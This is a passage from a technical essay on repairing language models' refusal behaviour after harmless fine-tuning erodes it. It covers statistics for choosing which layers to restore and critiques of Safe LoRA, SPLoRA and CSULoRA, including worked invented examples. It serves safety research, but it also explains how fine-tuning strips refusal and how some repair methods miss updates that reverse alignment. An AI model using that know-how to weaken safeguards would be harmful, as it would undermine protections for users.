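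If τ is the standard deviation of a layer's true effect between runs, and v/n is the variance due to testing each run on n prompts, the standard error of the average effect over R runs is

√((τ² + v/n) / R)

More prompts reduce only v/n, whereas more runs reduce both parts. Take an invented case in which the effect of restoring layer 20 varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, 8% of answers change at random (which makes v equal to 800), and each run gets its own prompts:

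| Design | Answers per model version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 400 prompts | 400 | 6.2 points |
| 1 run, 4,000 prompts | 4,000 | 6.0 points |
| 5 runs, 80 prompts each | 400 | 3.0 points |
| 5 runs, 400 prompts each | 2,000 | 2.8 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the original 400 over five runs halves it. Five runs with 400 prompts each provide only five observations of the layer's effect. Pooling all the answers into one McNemar's test would treat them as 2,000 independent observations and produce a very small p-value even for a layer that worked in only two runs.

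A sound test is to choose the layer on one run and restore the same layer in several new ones. If restoring it had no consistent effect, the chance of an improvement in all of, say, five new runs would be at most 1 in 32. Repeating the whole scan in each run takes more compute, but it also shows whether the same layer comes first each time. With 32 equally useless layers, the same one would come first in three runs about once in 1,000 tries. That figure would be too low if every run used the same prompts, or if some layers change many more answers than others, because those layers have more extreme scores and come first more often by chance.

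There is no published refusal scan to draw on, so we don't know how often the best layer changes between seeds. In other experiments, extra seeds have overturned conclusions in both directions. Hu and Tang's first three runs on a set of banking questions suggested that accepting the best-scoring rewrite made the model worse. Eight new runs ended an average of only 0.6 points below the starting accuracy, and accuracy fell in four of them.

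The opposite happened in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026), which studied a way to train image classifiers faster. An earlier version of the paper attributed a small loss of accuracy to variation between seeds, but with five seeds the loss appeared every time and averaged 0.46 points.

Repeating the same fine-tuning with new seeds tests only whether the best layer is the same each time for that fine-tuning, so a claim about harmless fine-tuning in general also needs runs on different data.

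### How stable the choice is under new examples

Liu and colleagues developed a method that picks the layer whose attention is best deleted for a given task. They tested how stable this choice is with a bootstrap, which repeats the selection on many resampled sets of examples and counts how often each layer is chosen. They ran 50 repeats on two tasks, one in maths and one in reasoning about objects in images, with 10, 15 and 20 examples. They describe the choices as "highly concentrated", with different layers chosen for the two tasks.

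This is encouraging, since 10 examples seem far too few to separate 32 layers. But part of the concentration may come from the selection rule. Layers often tie with so few examples, and Liu and colleagues break ties by adding examples or, if that fails, by choosing the tied layer nearest the end of the network. This rule can pick the same layer repeatedly even if that layer is no better than the others. It would favour late layers on both tasks, though, so the different locations suggest it isn't the whole explanation.

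The gains on unused examples were less steady. Averaged over ten tasks, deleting the chosen attention raised LLaVA-Next's accuracy by 3.9, 5.4 and 2.7 points with 10, 15 and 20 examples. For the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the changes were +1.7, +1.4 and −0.3 points. On engineering questions, LLaVA-Next's changes were +1.1, +8.3 and −3.6 points. Its largest gain, 10.4 points in physical geography, seems to be three more correct answers on a 29-question test, judging by the steps between scores.

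The averages may also be somewhat too high because Liu and colleagues concentrated on tasks where the original model did poorly and set aside tasks where deleting layers hadn't helped.

A refusal scan can use the same technique by resampling the saved answers, without generating new ones. If layer 12 ranks first in 95% of the resamples, its lead doesn't depend on a handful of prompts. If layers 12 and 20 each rank first about half the time, refusal scores can't separate them, and the choice can be based on task retention. But the resamples all come from one prompt set and preserve its chance differences, so the layer that ranked first in the original scan will rank first in a disproportionate share of resamples even when all layers are equally useless. Liu and colleagues also resampled examples for a fixed model, so their result doesn't show what would happen with another training seed.

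### Trying every combination

Pasichnyk's paper also contains a much more thorough test of layer selection. The test used ResNet-18, an image classifier with seven groups of layers, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. For the images it got wrong, Pasichnyk measured how strongly the error depended on the weights in each group and chose the three groups with the largest gradients. Retraining only those three gave a net reduction of 6 errors out of 452. In an earlier version of the paper, Pasichnyk presented this as evidence that the gradients show which layers to repair.

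Seven groups give only 35 possible sets of three, so Pasichnyk retrained each one, starting from a second trained model that made 453 errors. The best set removed 18 errors and the worst added 20. The set chosen using the gradients removed 7 and ranked 11th. A random choice would do at least as well 11 times in 35, for a p-value of 0.31.

The ranking doesn't assume normal distributions or independence, because the 35 results are the null distribution for a random pick. It also cast doubt on an earlier result. In the previous experiments, the best of several repair variants had removed 22 errors, but when Pasichnyk retrained the same three groups under the standard procedure, they removed 9. Such a drop is typical of the winner's curse, although the change of procedure may have contributed.

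Even the removal of 18 errors may be luck. In one earlier test, retraining the gradient-chosen set corrected 62 answers and spoiled 55, so 117 answers changed. If those changes were random, the net result would have a standard deviation of √117, or about 11 errors, and the best of 35 independent sets would remove about 23. The real sets overlap, which lowers that figure, and they may not all change as many answers. Still, chance in the sample of test images could produce the whole range of results, from 18 errors removed to 20 added. Repeating the retraining of the gradient-chosen set removed a net 7 errors and then 8, but both repeats used the same test images. They therefore show only that the training is repeatable, though Pasichnyk cites them as evidence that the results aren't noise.

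The gradients were somewhat more useful for identifying groups to leave alone. Only four of the 35 sets came entirely from the four groups with the smallest gradients, and the three worst sets were all among them. This is hard to attribute to chance, but the three sets overlap heavily, and Pasichnyk noticed the pattern only after the original claim had failed. Sets that included the group with the largest gradient removed 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4.

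The experiment retrained layers instead of restoring them, and it used one small image model, so its results don't show which layers to restore for refusal. The method still applies directly. A single-layer scan already tries every layer, so it can also test any shortcut for finding the best one. If the shortcut's choice ranks first out of 32, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, and if it ranks second, the p-value is about 0.06. One scan is therefore borderline evidence at best that the shortcut works, and a convincing case needs scans of several fine-tuned models. Testing every combination of layers soon becomes impractical, since a 32-layer model has 4,960 sets of three layers.

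## Restoring a block of layers or the top few

Sometimes no single layer in a scan passes the tests, but restoring several layers at once may still work. Finding the right set is harder than finding one layer, because single-layer scores poorly predict the effect of restoring layers together, and a 32-layer model has over four billion possible sets.

### How a scan can miss a repair

Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt whenever its refusal margin, the score of its best refusal opening minus the score of its best compliant opening, is positive. The margin is +3 in the aligned checkpoint. Fine-tuning then changes ten layers, and each change lowers the margin by 0.5. The margin falls to −2, so the model answers the prompt.

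Restoring any one of the ten layers raises the margin to −1.5, and the model still answers. Restoring four raises it to zero, and the model refuses again only when a fifth is restored. If the scan counts refusals on this prompt, each of the ten layers gets the same score as the 22 layers that did no damage.

Margins vary across real prompts, so a few will be close enough to zero for restoring one layer to change the outcome. The next table assumes that margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

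| Damaged layers restored | Average margin | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 2% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 7% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 16% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | +0.5 | 69% |
| 7 | +1.5 | 93% |
| 10 | +3.0 | over 99% |

The first layer adds less than 5 percentage points, while the fifth adds 19. In a scan with 100 prompts, chance alone can easily produce a 5-point gain for the best of 32 useless layers, so the ten useful ones could look like noise.

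Recording the margin itself avoids much of this problem. In the example, each of the ten layers would show a gain of 0.5 on every prompt, and the other 22 would show no gain. Real effects won't be this even, and the gains from single layers may not sum when those layers are restored together. But a scan that finds many small gains in the margin and few new refusals is a good reason to try restoring several layers at once.

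Nobody knows how often harmless fine-tuning spreads its damage like this. Some evidence suggests that refusal itself doesn't depend on one layer. In informal experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deleting the refusal direction from the internal states of every layer except the most influential one still stopped the model from refusing. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all layers share one residual stream, so deleting the direction in the next layer also deletes whatever the spared layer had just added along it.

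*RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusal during fine-tuning, reports that the damage is strongest across the mid-to-late layers. This suggests that a band of layers is involved rather than a single one. The new task and safety also interfere with each other most in those layers, so restoring the whole band might recover the most refusal but also lose the most skill at the new task.

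### When the second layer adds nothing

The opposite failure occurs when two layers each look excellent in the scan but repair the same thing. Fine-tuning might make layer 12 write something into the residual stream that layer 20 then turns into a compliant answer. Restoring either layer breaks the chain, and restoring the other as well achieves little more. The size of the overlap is

interaction = gain from restoring both − gain from the first alone − gain from the second alone

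A negative interaction means that the layers overlap, and a positive one means that they do more together than their separate scores suggest.

In the invented 32-layer scan, restoring layer 12 gained 36 points of refusal, layer 20 gained 24 and layer 14 gained 2. Suppose restoring layers 12 and 20 together gains 38 points, and restoring layers 14 and 20 together gains 34. The interaction is then −22 for layers 12 and 20, and +8 for layers 14 and 20. Someone who restored the two layers with the largest individual gains would gain only 2 points more than from layer 12 alone, and would never test layers 14 and 20 together, where layer 14 adds 10 points.

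Most of that −22 comes from the scale. Only 40 points of refusal were lost, so two layers that gain 36 and 24 separately can't gain 60 together. The activation oracles studied by Bersia and Gaintseva show the same ceiling in real data. For the oracle trained on the word "flag", removing the adapter from layers 12 to 17 raised the probability of the secret word from 0.25 to about 0.69, and removing it from layers 18 to 23 instead raised the probability to about 0.73. Adding both gains to the starting value would give 1.16, which is above the maximum probability of 1. On the log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, adding both gains in full would give a probability of about 0.95. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't remove both ranges together, so nobody knows whether their effects overlap. For refusal, interactions are better calculated from the margin than from the refusal rate.

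Two published experiments found little benefit from a second layer, though neither restored old weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried SLDR's repair adapter on each of its two layers alone, the one that most increases refusal when strengthened and the one that most reduces it:

| Layers with a repair adapter | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-increasing layer | 0.2% | 0.2% |
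| Refusal-reducing layer | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues say that using both layers is essential, but in each model one layer alone did at least as well as the pair. The scores differ in steps of 0.1 points, which suggests that there were about 1,000 test prompts and that several of these differences amount to one or two answers. The adapters were also trained on examples of safe answers to harmful prompts. Training an adapter on almost any layer can probably produce refusals, whereas restoring a layer can only undo the changes fine-tuning made to it.

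Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of layers in vision-language models. For each task, they deleted the attention in the layer where deletion helped most, then tried also deleting it in each of the other layers. For many tasks, the second deletion brought little or no improvement, and they infer that few layers are harmful. But they fixed the first layer before looking for the second, so in a 32-layer model they tried only 31 of the 496 possible pairs for each task. They would have missed two layers that help only when deleted together. Each deletion also removes useful computation, so a second deletion is less likely to help than a second restoration.

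### Top-k, greedy addition and blocks

Three simple procedures can choose a set of layers without testing every possible set. The table shows how many restored versions of a 32-layer model need measuring under each procedure and under an exhaustive search.

| Procedure | How it works | Models to measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, up to four layers | Restore the highest-ranked layers from the scan | 35 | Overlap between layers, and layers that help only in combination |
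| Greedy addition, up to four layers | Keep the best layer, then add whichever layer helps most, and so on | 122 | Layers that help only in combination |
| Contiguous blocks | Try every run of adjacent layers | 528 | Useful layers that are far apart |
| Every set of four | Try them all | 35,960 | Sets of any other size |

A 32-layer model has 32 blocks of consecutive layers that start at layer 0, 31 that start at layer 1, and so on, for a total of 32 × 33 / 2 = 528. This includes the 32 single layers and the whole model. There are 32 × 31 × 30 × 29 / 24 = 35,960 sets of four layers, adjacent or not. With 200 harmful prompts per restored model and ten answers per second, measuring all the blocks takes about three hours, and measuring all the sets of four takes more than eight days.

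Top-k needs the fewest measurements, because after the scan it takes only one more for each larger set. Some methods need even fewer because they rank layers by comparing their weights instead of testing them. Top-k works well if the effects of the layers roughly add up. Greedy addition handles layers whose effects overlap, because it selects each new layer by what it adds to those already restored. It does badly when restoring any single layer doesn't help, as when the updates to layers 12 and 14 are each enough to remove refusal. The block search would find that pair, though it would also restore layer 13.

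Greedy addition should also measure the new skill at each step. In the invented model, a search based only on refusal starts with layer 12, which lowers task accuracy by 12 points, and every later set includes that loss. A search that rejects any set losing more than 2 points of accuracy starts with layer 20 instead and can then add layer 14.

The same search can also run backwards. It starts from the aligned checkpoint and puts fine-tuned layers back one at a time, each time choosing the layer that brings back the most skill for the least loss of refusal. If either of two updates is enough to remove refusal, putting back either one causes an obvious drop, so the search keeps the aligned version of both layers. In the margin example, the search could put back five of the ten damaging layers without losing a refusal, but the margin would fall from +3 to +0.5, and slightly different wording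 might then be enough to get an answer. Measuring the margin at every step would reveal this decline.

### Why searching only blocks limits selection bias

Under the earlier assumption that 8 answers in 100 change at random, the best-scoring of 32 layers with no real effect appears to gain 5.9 points by chance. With 528 independent candidates, the chance gain is about 8.6 points, and with 35,960 it is 11.8. Blocks overlap heavily, so their scores are correlated and the true figure for them is probably lower. But restoring many layers changes more answers than restoring one, which raises the figure.

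Comparing overlapping blocks also helps identify results that are due to chance. If restoring layers 12 to 17 works well, restoring layers 12 to 16 or 13 to 18 should usually work fairly well. A block that scores far better than all its neighbours is more likely to owe its score to chance. Sets of scattered layers have neighbours too, but a search rarely measures enough of them to make this comparison.

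Adjacent layers may also work well together because restoring them as a block creates fewer boundaries between old and new layers. Fine-tuning trained the layers to work with one another, so each boundary introduces a mismatch. A block in the middle of the network has two boundaries, while four scattered layers can have eight. It is unclear whether the boundaries do much harm, since a single restored layer also has two and the model usually still runs well.

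Restoring a single block can undo more fine-tuning than necessary when the useful layers are far apart. The smallest block containing layers 14 and 20 has seven layers, so restoring it also erases what the five layers in between learned. One compromise is to test eight separate blocks of four layers, take the best two or three, and then try moving their ends. The first pass takes only eight measurements, but it can split a good block between two that look weak.

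### Selective Layer Restoration

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, ran a full search over blocks of layers in three models, but to recover variety in the answers rather than refusal. Training a pretrained model to follow instructions tends to make its answers repetitive. Their method, Selective Layer Restoration, puts the pretrained weights back in one block of layers. When they asked a Llama chat model to name a US national park, all eight answers shown in the paper were Yellowstone. After they restored a block, the eight answers shown named eight different parks.

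Judging variety and quality on real tasks for hundreds of blocks would have been slow, so they chose the block with a simple proxy task. It has 40 prompts, such as one asking for a random integer from 0 to 5 and nothing else. For each prompt they recorded the probabilities of the model's first output token and calculated two scores:

quality = total probability of the valid answers

diversity = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

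Here p(v) is the probability of valid answer v, rescaled so that the probabilities of all valid answers sum to 1. Diversity is zero if the model always picks the same number and has a maximum of log 6, about 1.79, if all six are equally likely. They chose the block with the highest diversity among those that kept at least 90% of the chat model's quality score.

They count N(N − 1)/2 blocks, or 496 for 32 layers, excluding single layers. The search took about 30 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on one A100 GPU, 45 minutes for Qwen2.5-7B and an hour for Gemma-2-9B. It selected layers 12 to 17 in Llama, 12 to 27 in Qwen and 17 to 27 in Gemma.

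They then tested the chosen blocks on other tasks, which matters because choosing blocks by their proxy scores would bias the winners' scores upwards. One test had 40 questions that each had many correct answers, and each model answered every question 128 times. As controls, they restored the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the network. Precision in the table is the share of answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of the known correct answers that the model gave at least once.

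| Model | Restored layers | Precision | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 98.6% | 1.44 | 20.4% |
| | First six (0–5) | 97.0% | 1.41 | 20.1% |
| | Last six (26–31) | 90.1% | 1.77 | 27.4% |
| | Chosen six (12–17) | 96.8% | 2.32 | 46.1% |
| Gemma | None | 99.4% | 0.77 | 9.6% |
| | First 11 (0–10) | 99.2% | 0.79 | 9.4% |
| | Last 11 (31–41) | 95.1% | 1.57 | 23.0% |
| | Chosen 11 (17–27) | 97.8% | 1.83 | 30.7% |

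In both models, restoring the earliest layers did almost nothing. Restoring the last layers increased both variety and mistakes, and the chosen block did better on both measures. So the block's location mattered as well as its size.

The results for Qwen are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so its last 16 are layers 12 to 27, the same block that the search chose. The control and the chosen block should therefore give the same model, but the reported precision is 69.5% for one and 97.8% for the other, so at least one of the intervals or results must be wrong. Qwen's diversity scores for poems and stories are also identical to three decimals under all three methods compared, which looks like a copying error.

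The controls are also fairly easy to beat, because the first and last layers of a network often behave unusually. Llama has 27 possible blocks of six layers, most of them nearer the middle. Testing a few random middle blocks would show whether the block selected using the proxy is particularly good or just better than the ends. Safety claims also need controls of the same size. When Lee and colleagues froze the published safety layers of four models during harmful fine-tuning, they couldn't distinguish the result from freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

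Zhang, Wang and Soh also compared their method with averaging the weights of the pretrained and chat models throughout the network. This resembles the control of shrinking the whole update. They tuned the average on the same proxy task. In creative writing, block restoration raised diversity by 42.5% on average and lowered judged quality by 2.1%, while averaging raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. (These averages include the doubtful Qwen scores.)

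Restoring the chosen block raised the share of maths problems that Llama solved at least once in 64 tries from 66% to 95%, compared with 80% for averaging. The test used only problems that the chat model had failed when it always chose the most likely next word, so almost any changed model had room to improve on it. The comparison with averaging is fairer because both methods had that advantage.

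Recovering refusal involves the same operation, which is encouraging because a model with a block of older weights can still write good answers, and a proxy that takes little compute can help choose the block. A proxy for refusal could use the margin on harmful prompts, with limits on the margin for harmless prompts and on the loss of task accuracy.

But variety is a much less specific property than refusal. Many disturbances make a model's output more varied, as the late blocks show, but few would make it refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Zhang, Wang and Soh also undid part of an entire post-training process, which is a larger change than a small later fine-tune.

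The older weights in Zhang, Wang and Soh's method also come from before safety training, so restoring them in a chat model might weaken refusal. In Llama, the chosen block includes layers 13 to 15, which made a large difference to refusal in the patching experiments by Lee and colleagues. Zhang, Wang and Soh didn't test their models on harmful prompts, so anyone using the method on a chat model should measure refusal before and after.

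### What each extra layer costs

Restoring more layers tends to recover more refusal, but each restored layer loses what it learned about the new task. If the skill were spread evenly over 32 layers and the losses added up, restoring five layers would leave a task retention of 0.84 and restoring 16 would leave 0.50. Restoring every layer returns the aligned checkpoint, so a large enough set can always recover refusal, and recovering it doesn't by itself show that the repair is good.

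The trade-off is easiest to see by plotting task retention (horizontal axis) against the recovery fraction (vertical axis). The fine-tuned checkpoint is at the bottom right and the aligned checkpoint is at the top left. Each restored set of layers is a point, and the best sets are towards the top right. Restoring progressively more layers traces a path from the fine-tuned checkpoint to the aligned one, though the path need not be smooth.

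Scaling down the whole fine-tuning update in small steps also produces a range of models between the fine-tuned model and the original. This doesn't require choosing layers, so restoring a set of layers is only worthwhile if it gives a better trade-off between refusal and task performance than scaling does. The table continues the invented example.

| Restored | Refusal | Task accuracy | Recovery fraction | Task retention |
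|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 20 | 79% | 79% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Layers 14 and 20 | 89% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Layers 14 to 20 | 91% | 76% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Layers 12 and 20 | 93% | 67% | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Whole update × 0.8 | 63% | 78% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Whole update × 0.5 | 75% | 71% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Everything | 95% | 60% | 1 | 0 |

At a task retention of 0.90, restoring layers 14 and 20 recovers 0.85 of the lost refusal, while shrinking the update recovers 0.20. Restoring layers 12 and 20, the top two in the scan, recovers slightly more refusal but loses most of the new skill.

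When Zhang, Wang and Soh fixed the first restored layer of a block and moved the last one further up the network, diversity on their proxy task rose steadily and quality fell gradually. For each of the three unmodified chat models, some restored blocks scored at least as well as the original on both measures and better on one. A refusal repair might likewise leave the new skill intact at first, if the restored layer's update had contributed little to it.

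The pass mark set before the search should determine how many layers to restore. If the repair must recover at least 0.8 of the lost refusal and lower accuracy by at most 2 points, restoring layer 20 alone recovers too little refusal, and restoring the block from 14 to 20 lowers accuracy too much. Restoring only layers 14 and 20 meets both limits and would pass if over-refusal also stayed within its limit. When several sets pass, the one with the highest task retention is the natural choice, since the extra refusal from a larger set was not required.

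Without a pass mark, one can compare what each step gains and loses. Restoring layers 14 and 20 instead of layer 20 alone raises recovery by 0.25 and lowers retention by 0.05. Restoring the whole block raises recovery by another 0.05 and lowers retention by another 0.10. Someone who values the two fractions equally would stop at two layers, but a developer of a chatbot for teenagers might reasonably restore the whole block.

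Small differences on the graph may be due to chance. If 8% of task answers change at random, a test with 300 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points, or 0.08 in task retention when fine-tuning gained 20 points. The 2-point difference between restoring layers 14 and 20 and restoring the full block could therefore be noise. The sets along the upper edge of the graph were also selected as the best from a large search, so they are worth measuring again with new harmful prompts and a larger task test before choosing one.

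## Choosing layers and adapters from their weights

Searching over sets of layers can mean testing hundreds of restored models. Four published methods choose what to repair without generating any answers. They compare each adapter with the change that alignment training made to the same matrix, and assume that the adapters least similar to that change damage refusal the most.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), often written SafeLoRA, introduced the comparison that the other methods build on. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposed SPLoRA, and Djuhera and colleagues (2025) proposed SafeMERGE. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) added a version that shrinks parts of an adapter. The table starts with the method closest to plain restoration.

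| Method | What it does | Safety data | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLoRA | Removes the flagged adapters, which restores those matrices exactly | None | How many to remove |
| Safe LoRA | Replaces each flagged adapter with a projected version of itself | None | A similarity threshold, or how many to project |
| CSULoRA | Shrinks parts of every adapter | None | Nothing for each model, but the method has two fixed constants |
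| SafeMERGE | Blends each flagged adapter with one from a safety-tuned model | 100 to 2,500 examples | A threshold, a blending weight and a safety-tuned model |

All four also need an unaligned version of the model, usually the base model released alongside the chat model. If there isn't one, a copy of the aligned checkpoint fine-tuned on a few harmful examples can take its place. Hsu and colleagues got almost the same repair with either.

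### How Safe LoRA scores an adapter

For each matrix, Safe LoRA takes the difference between the aligned and base weights and builds a projector from it:

V = W_aligned − W_base

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying an update ΔW by Ĉ is meant to keep only the part that changes the matrix's output in the directions that alignment training changed. The score is the cosine similarity between the update and its projected version:

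similarity = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖ĈΔW‖)

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with ĈΔW. Users can instead project the k adapters with the lowest similarity. With a LoRA adapter, only B has to change, because Ĉ(BA) = (ĈB)A.

Calculating the inverse took 2.17 seconds per matrix on a fast GPU, so Hsu and colleagues normally use a shortcut that takes 0.0086 seconds:

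C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Suppose a matrix turns one input number into two output numbers, so every update is a pair of numbers. Suppose also that alignment training added V = (0.8, 0.6). Because V has length 1, both formulas give the same projector, with rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36).

| Update | Projected update | Similarity | Distance between the two | Result with τ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.80 | 0.6 | Keep |
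| (3, 0) | (1.92, 1.44) | 0.80 | 1.8 | Keep |
| (1, −1) | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.14 | 1.4 | Replace |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0 | Keep |

Safe LoRA replaces (1, −1) with (0.16, 0.12), which removes 86% of its length. Plain restoration would replace it with (0, 0).

The method gives a perfect score to the update in the last row, (−0.8, −0.6), even though this update completely undoes alignment training and returns the matrix to its base weights. An update and its opposite have the same similarity whatever V is, and the similarity is never negative. Djuhera and colleagues describe the flagged adapters as orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction, but the formula can only detect the orthogonal ones. V also contains everything else the model learned between its base and chat versions, such as how to hold a conversation.

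If V is square, as it is for the attention matrices of Llama-2-7B, the inverse in the exact projector exists only when V has full rank. The projector is then the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues still report a large safety gain with the exact projector, so their calculation presumably involved rounding error or an approximate inverse.

The shortcut avoids this by giving more weight to the directions that alignment training changed most. But its output also depends on the size of V. In the example, if alignment training had moved the weights only a tenth as far, the similarities would stay the same, but the shortcut would make every projected update ten times smaller. Safe LoRA would then have almost the same effect as plain restoration on the adapters it flags.

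### Safe LoRA's results

Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, with adapters on the query and value matrices of its 32 layers. They count each adapted matrix as a layer, for a total of 64. Using a threshold of 0.35, they projected seven of these, or 11%. They also projected seven when the training data were entirely harmless.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summary score | Attack success |
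|---|---|---|
| Aligned checkpoint | 34.0% | 3.0% |
| Trained on harmless dialogues | 49.6% | 9.7% |
| The same, after Safe LoRA | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Trained on dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| The same, after Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 8.8% |

The summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary. The attack success rates are consistent with a set of 330 prompts, so the model failed to refuse 32 of them after harmless training, compared with 13 after the repair and 10 for the aligned checkpoint. The recovery fraction is 0.86 with no loss of the new skill, but it is based on only 22 lost refusals. The refusal scorer is also lenient, counting any answer that contains "illegal" or even "Hello!" as a refusal.

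Fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data did much more damage, raising attack success to 86.7%. Safe LoRA reduced it to 6.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, the aligned checkpoint scored 6.31, the fine-tuned model 5.06 and the repaired model 5.62. The experiment provides little evidence about the trade-off between safety and a new skill, because the training hadn't added a skill that MT-Bench could detect. Deleting the whole adapter would have given both a lower attack success rate and a higher MT-Bench score than Safe LoRA did.

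Results on other models were weaker. After training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mixture with harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues projected about 35% of the adapters, which cut attack success from 20.6% to 10.3%. On a Gemma model, attack success fell from 93.3% to 32.4%, and the summary score fell from 50.0% to 46.5%.

### Removing the flagged adapters

SPLoRA is the published method closest to top-k restoration, because it sets the flagged adapters to zero. Ao and colleagues flag adapters by distance instead of cosine similarity. Where P is the exact projector, the distance for each adapter is

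d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖

and the score is

score = (range of d / interquartile range of d) × (d − average d)

The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the distances. Ao and colleagues call this score E-DIEM and present it as a better measure for high-dimensional weights. But it ranks the adapters in the same order as d, because the average and both ranges are the same for every adapter. SPLoRA removes the ten adapters with the highest scores, and plain distance would select the same ten.

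Distance and similarity can disagree about which adapter is worse. In the two-number example, (3, 0) is further from its projection than (1, −1) is, even though its direction is much closer to V's. Distance therefore tends to flag large updates, some of which may be large because the new task needed them. The exact projector also has the problem described earlier. If P were the identity matrix, every distance would be zero, so the code presumably calculates something slightly different from the printed formula.

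Ao and colleagues also tried projecting the adapters they had flagged with their score, as Safe LoRA does, instead of removing them. This allows comparisons between removal and projection, and between different choices of adapters. The table shows attack success rates for models trained on 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Chosen by similarity, projected (Safe LoRA) | Chosen by distance, projected | Chosen by distance, removed (SPLoRA) |
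|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2% | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 23.5% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.3% | 70.5% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 25.6% |

Once the adapters had been chosen, removing them worked about as well as projecting them, and better on Gemma. SPLoRA's summary scores ranged from 0.2 points below the fine-tuned model's to 2.5 points above. These results are encouraging for plain restoration, which is simpler and doesn't need a projector once the matrices have been chosen.

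The choice of adapters seems to have mattered less. In Llama-2, similarity mainly selected adapters in the first and last layers, while distance selected adapters throughout the network. With projection, switching between the two selections changed attack success by only 0.3 to 3.9 points, compared with a total reduction of 13 to 41 points. Both methods may have found useful adapters in different places, or undoing almost any ten updates might have helped. A test with ten random adapters could have checked the second explanation.

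Some of the reported numbers are also doubtful. After harmless training on Alpaca, SPLoRA reduced attack success on Llama-2 from 25.2% to 4.6%, but the paper reports an average harmfulness score of 0.79 for SPLoRA on a scale that starts at 1.

### Shrinking parts of an adapter

CSULoRA divides each update into four parts rather than sorting adapters into good and bad. It does this with two projectors built from the same V, one for the matrix's outputs and one for its inputs. Each projector keeps only the strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of V's squared norm, which prevents it from becoming the identity matrix.

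One part of the update lies inside both subspaces, two parts lie inside only one, and the last lies outside both. CSULoRA leaves the first part unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

E_ref = E_inside + 0.05 × E_total

where E is the squared norm of the part in question, E_inside is that of the part inside both subspaces, and E_total is that of the whole update. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues derive the rule by looking for the update closest to the original when the three other parts carry a penalty. The next table applies it to two invented adapters.

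| Part of the update | Adapter A: share of squared norm | Adapter A: multiplier | Adapter B: share of squared norm | Adapter B: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside both subspaces | 50% | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| Inside the output subspace only | 20% | 0.73 | 15% | 0.40 |
| Inside the input subspace only | 20% | 0.73 | 15% | 0.40 |
| Outside both | 10% | 0.85 | 65% | 0.13 |

Adapter A keeps 89% of its norm and adapter B keeps 33%. An adapter entirely outside both subspaces would keep only 5%, which is nearly the same as removing it. In adapter A, the part outside both subspaces shrinks less than the parts inside only one, because the multiplier depends on a part's size and not on how badly it is aligned. Like Safe LoRA, the method can miss an update that reverses alignment, because it leaves such an update unchanged if it lies inside both subspaces.

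Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. They measured task accuracy as the average score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. They measured attack success as the share of AdvBench prompts whose answers contain no refusal phrase.

| | Llama-3.2-3B: task accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: task accuracy | Gemma-3-4B: attack success |
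|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA, τ = 0.5 | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SPLoRA, ten adapters | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA restored all of the lost refusal on both models, while keeping 0.60 of the task gain on Llama and all of it on Gemma. The evidence comes from one training seed and an easy set of harmful prompts. The main comparison also doesn't include a uniformly shrunken adapter, so it's unclear how much of the benefit depends on dividing the update into four parts.

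### Adding safety training to the flagged adapters

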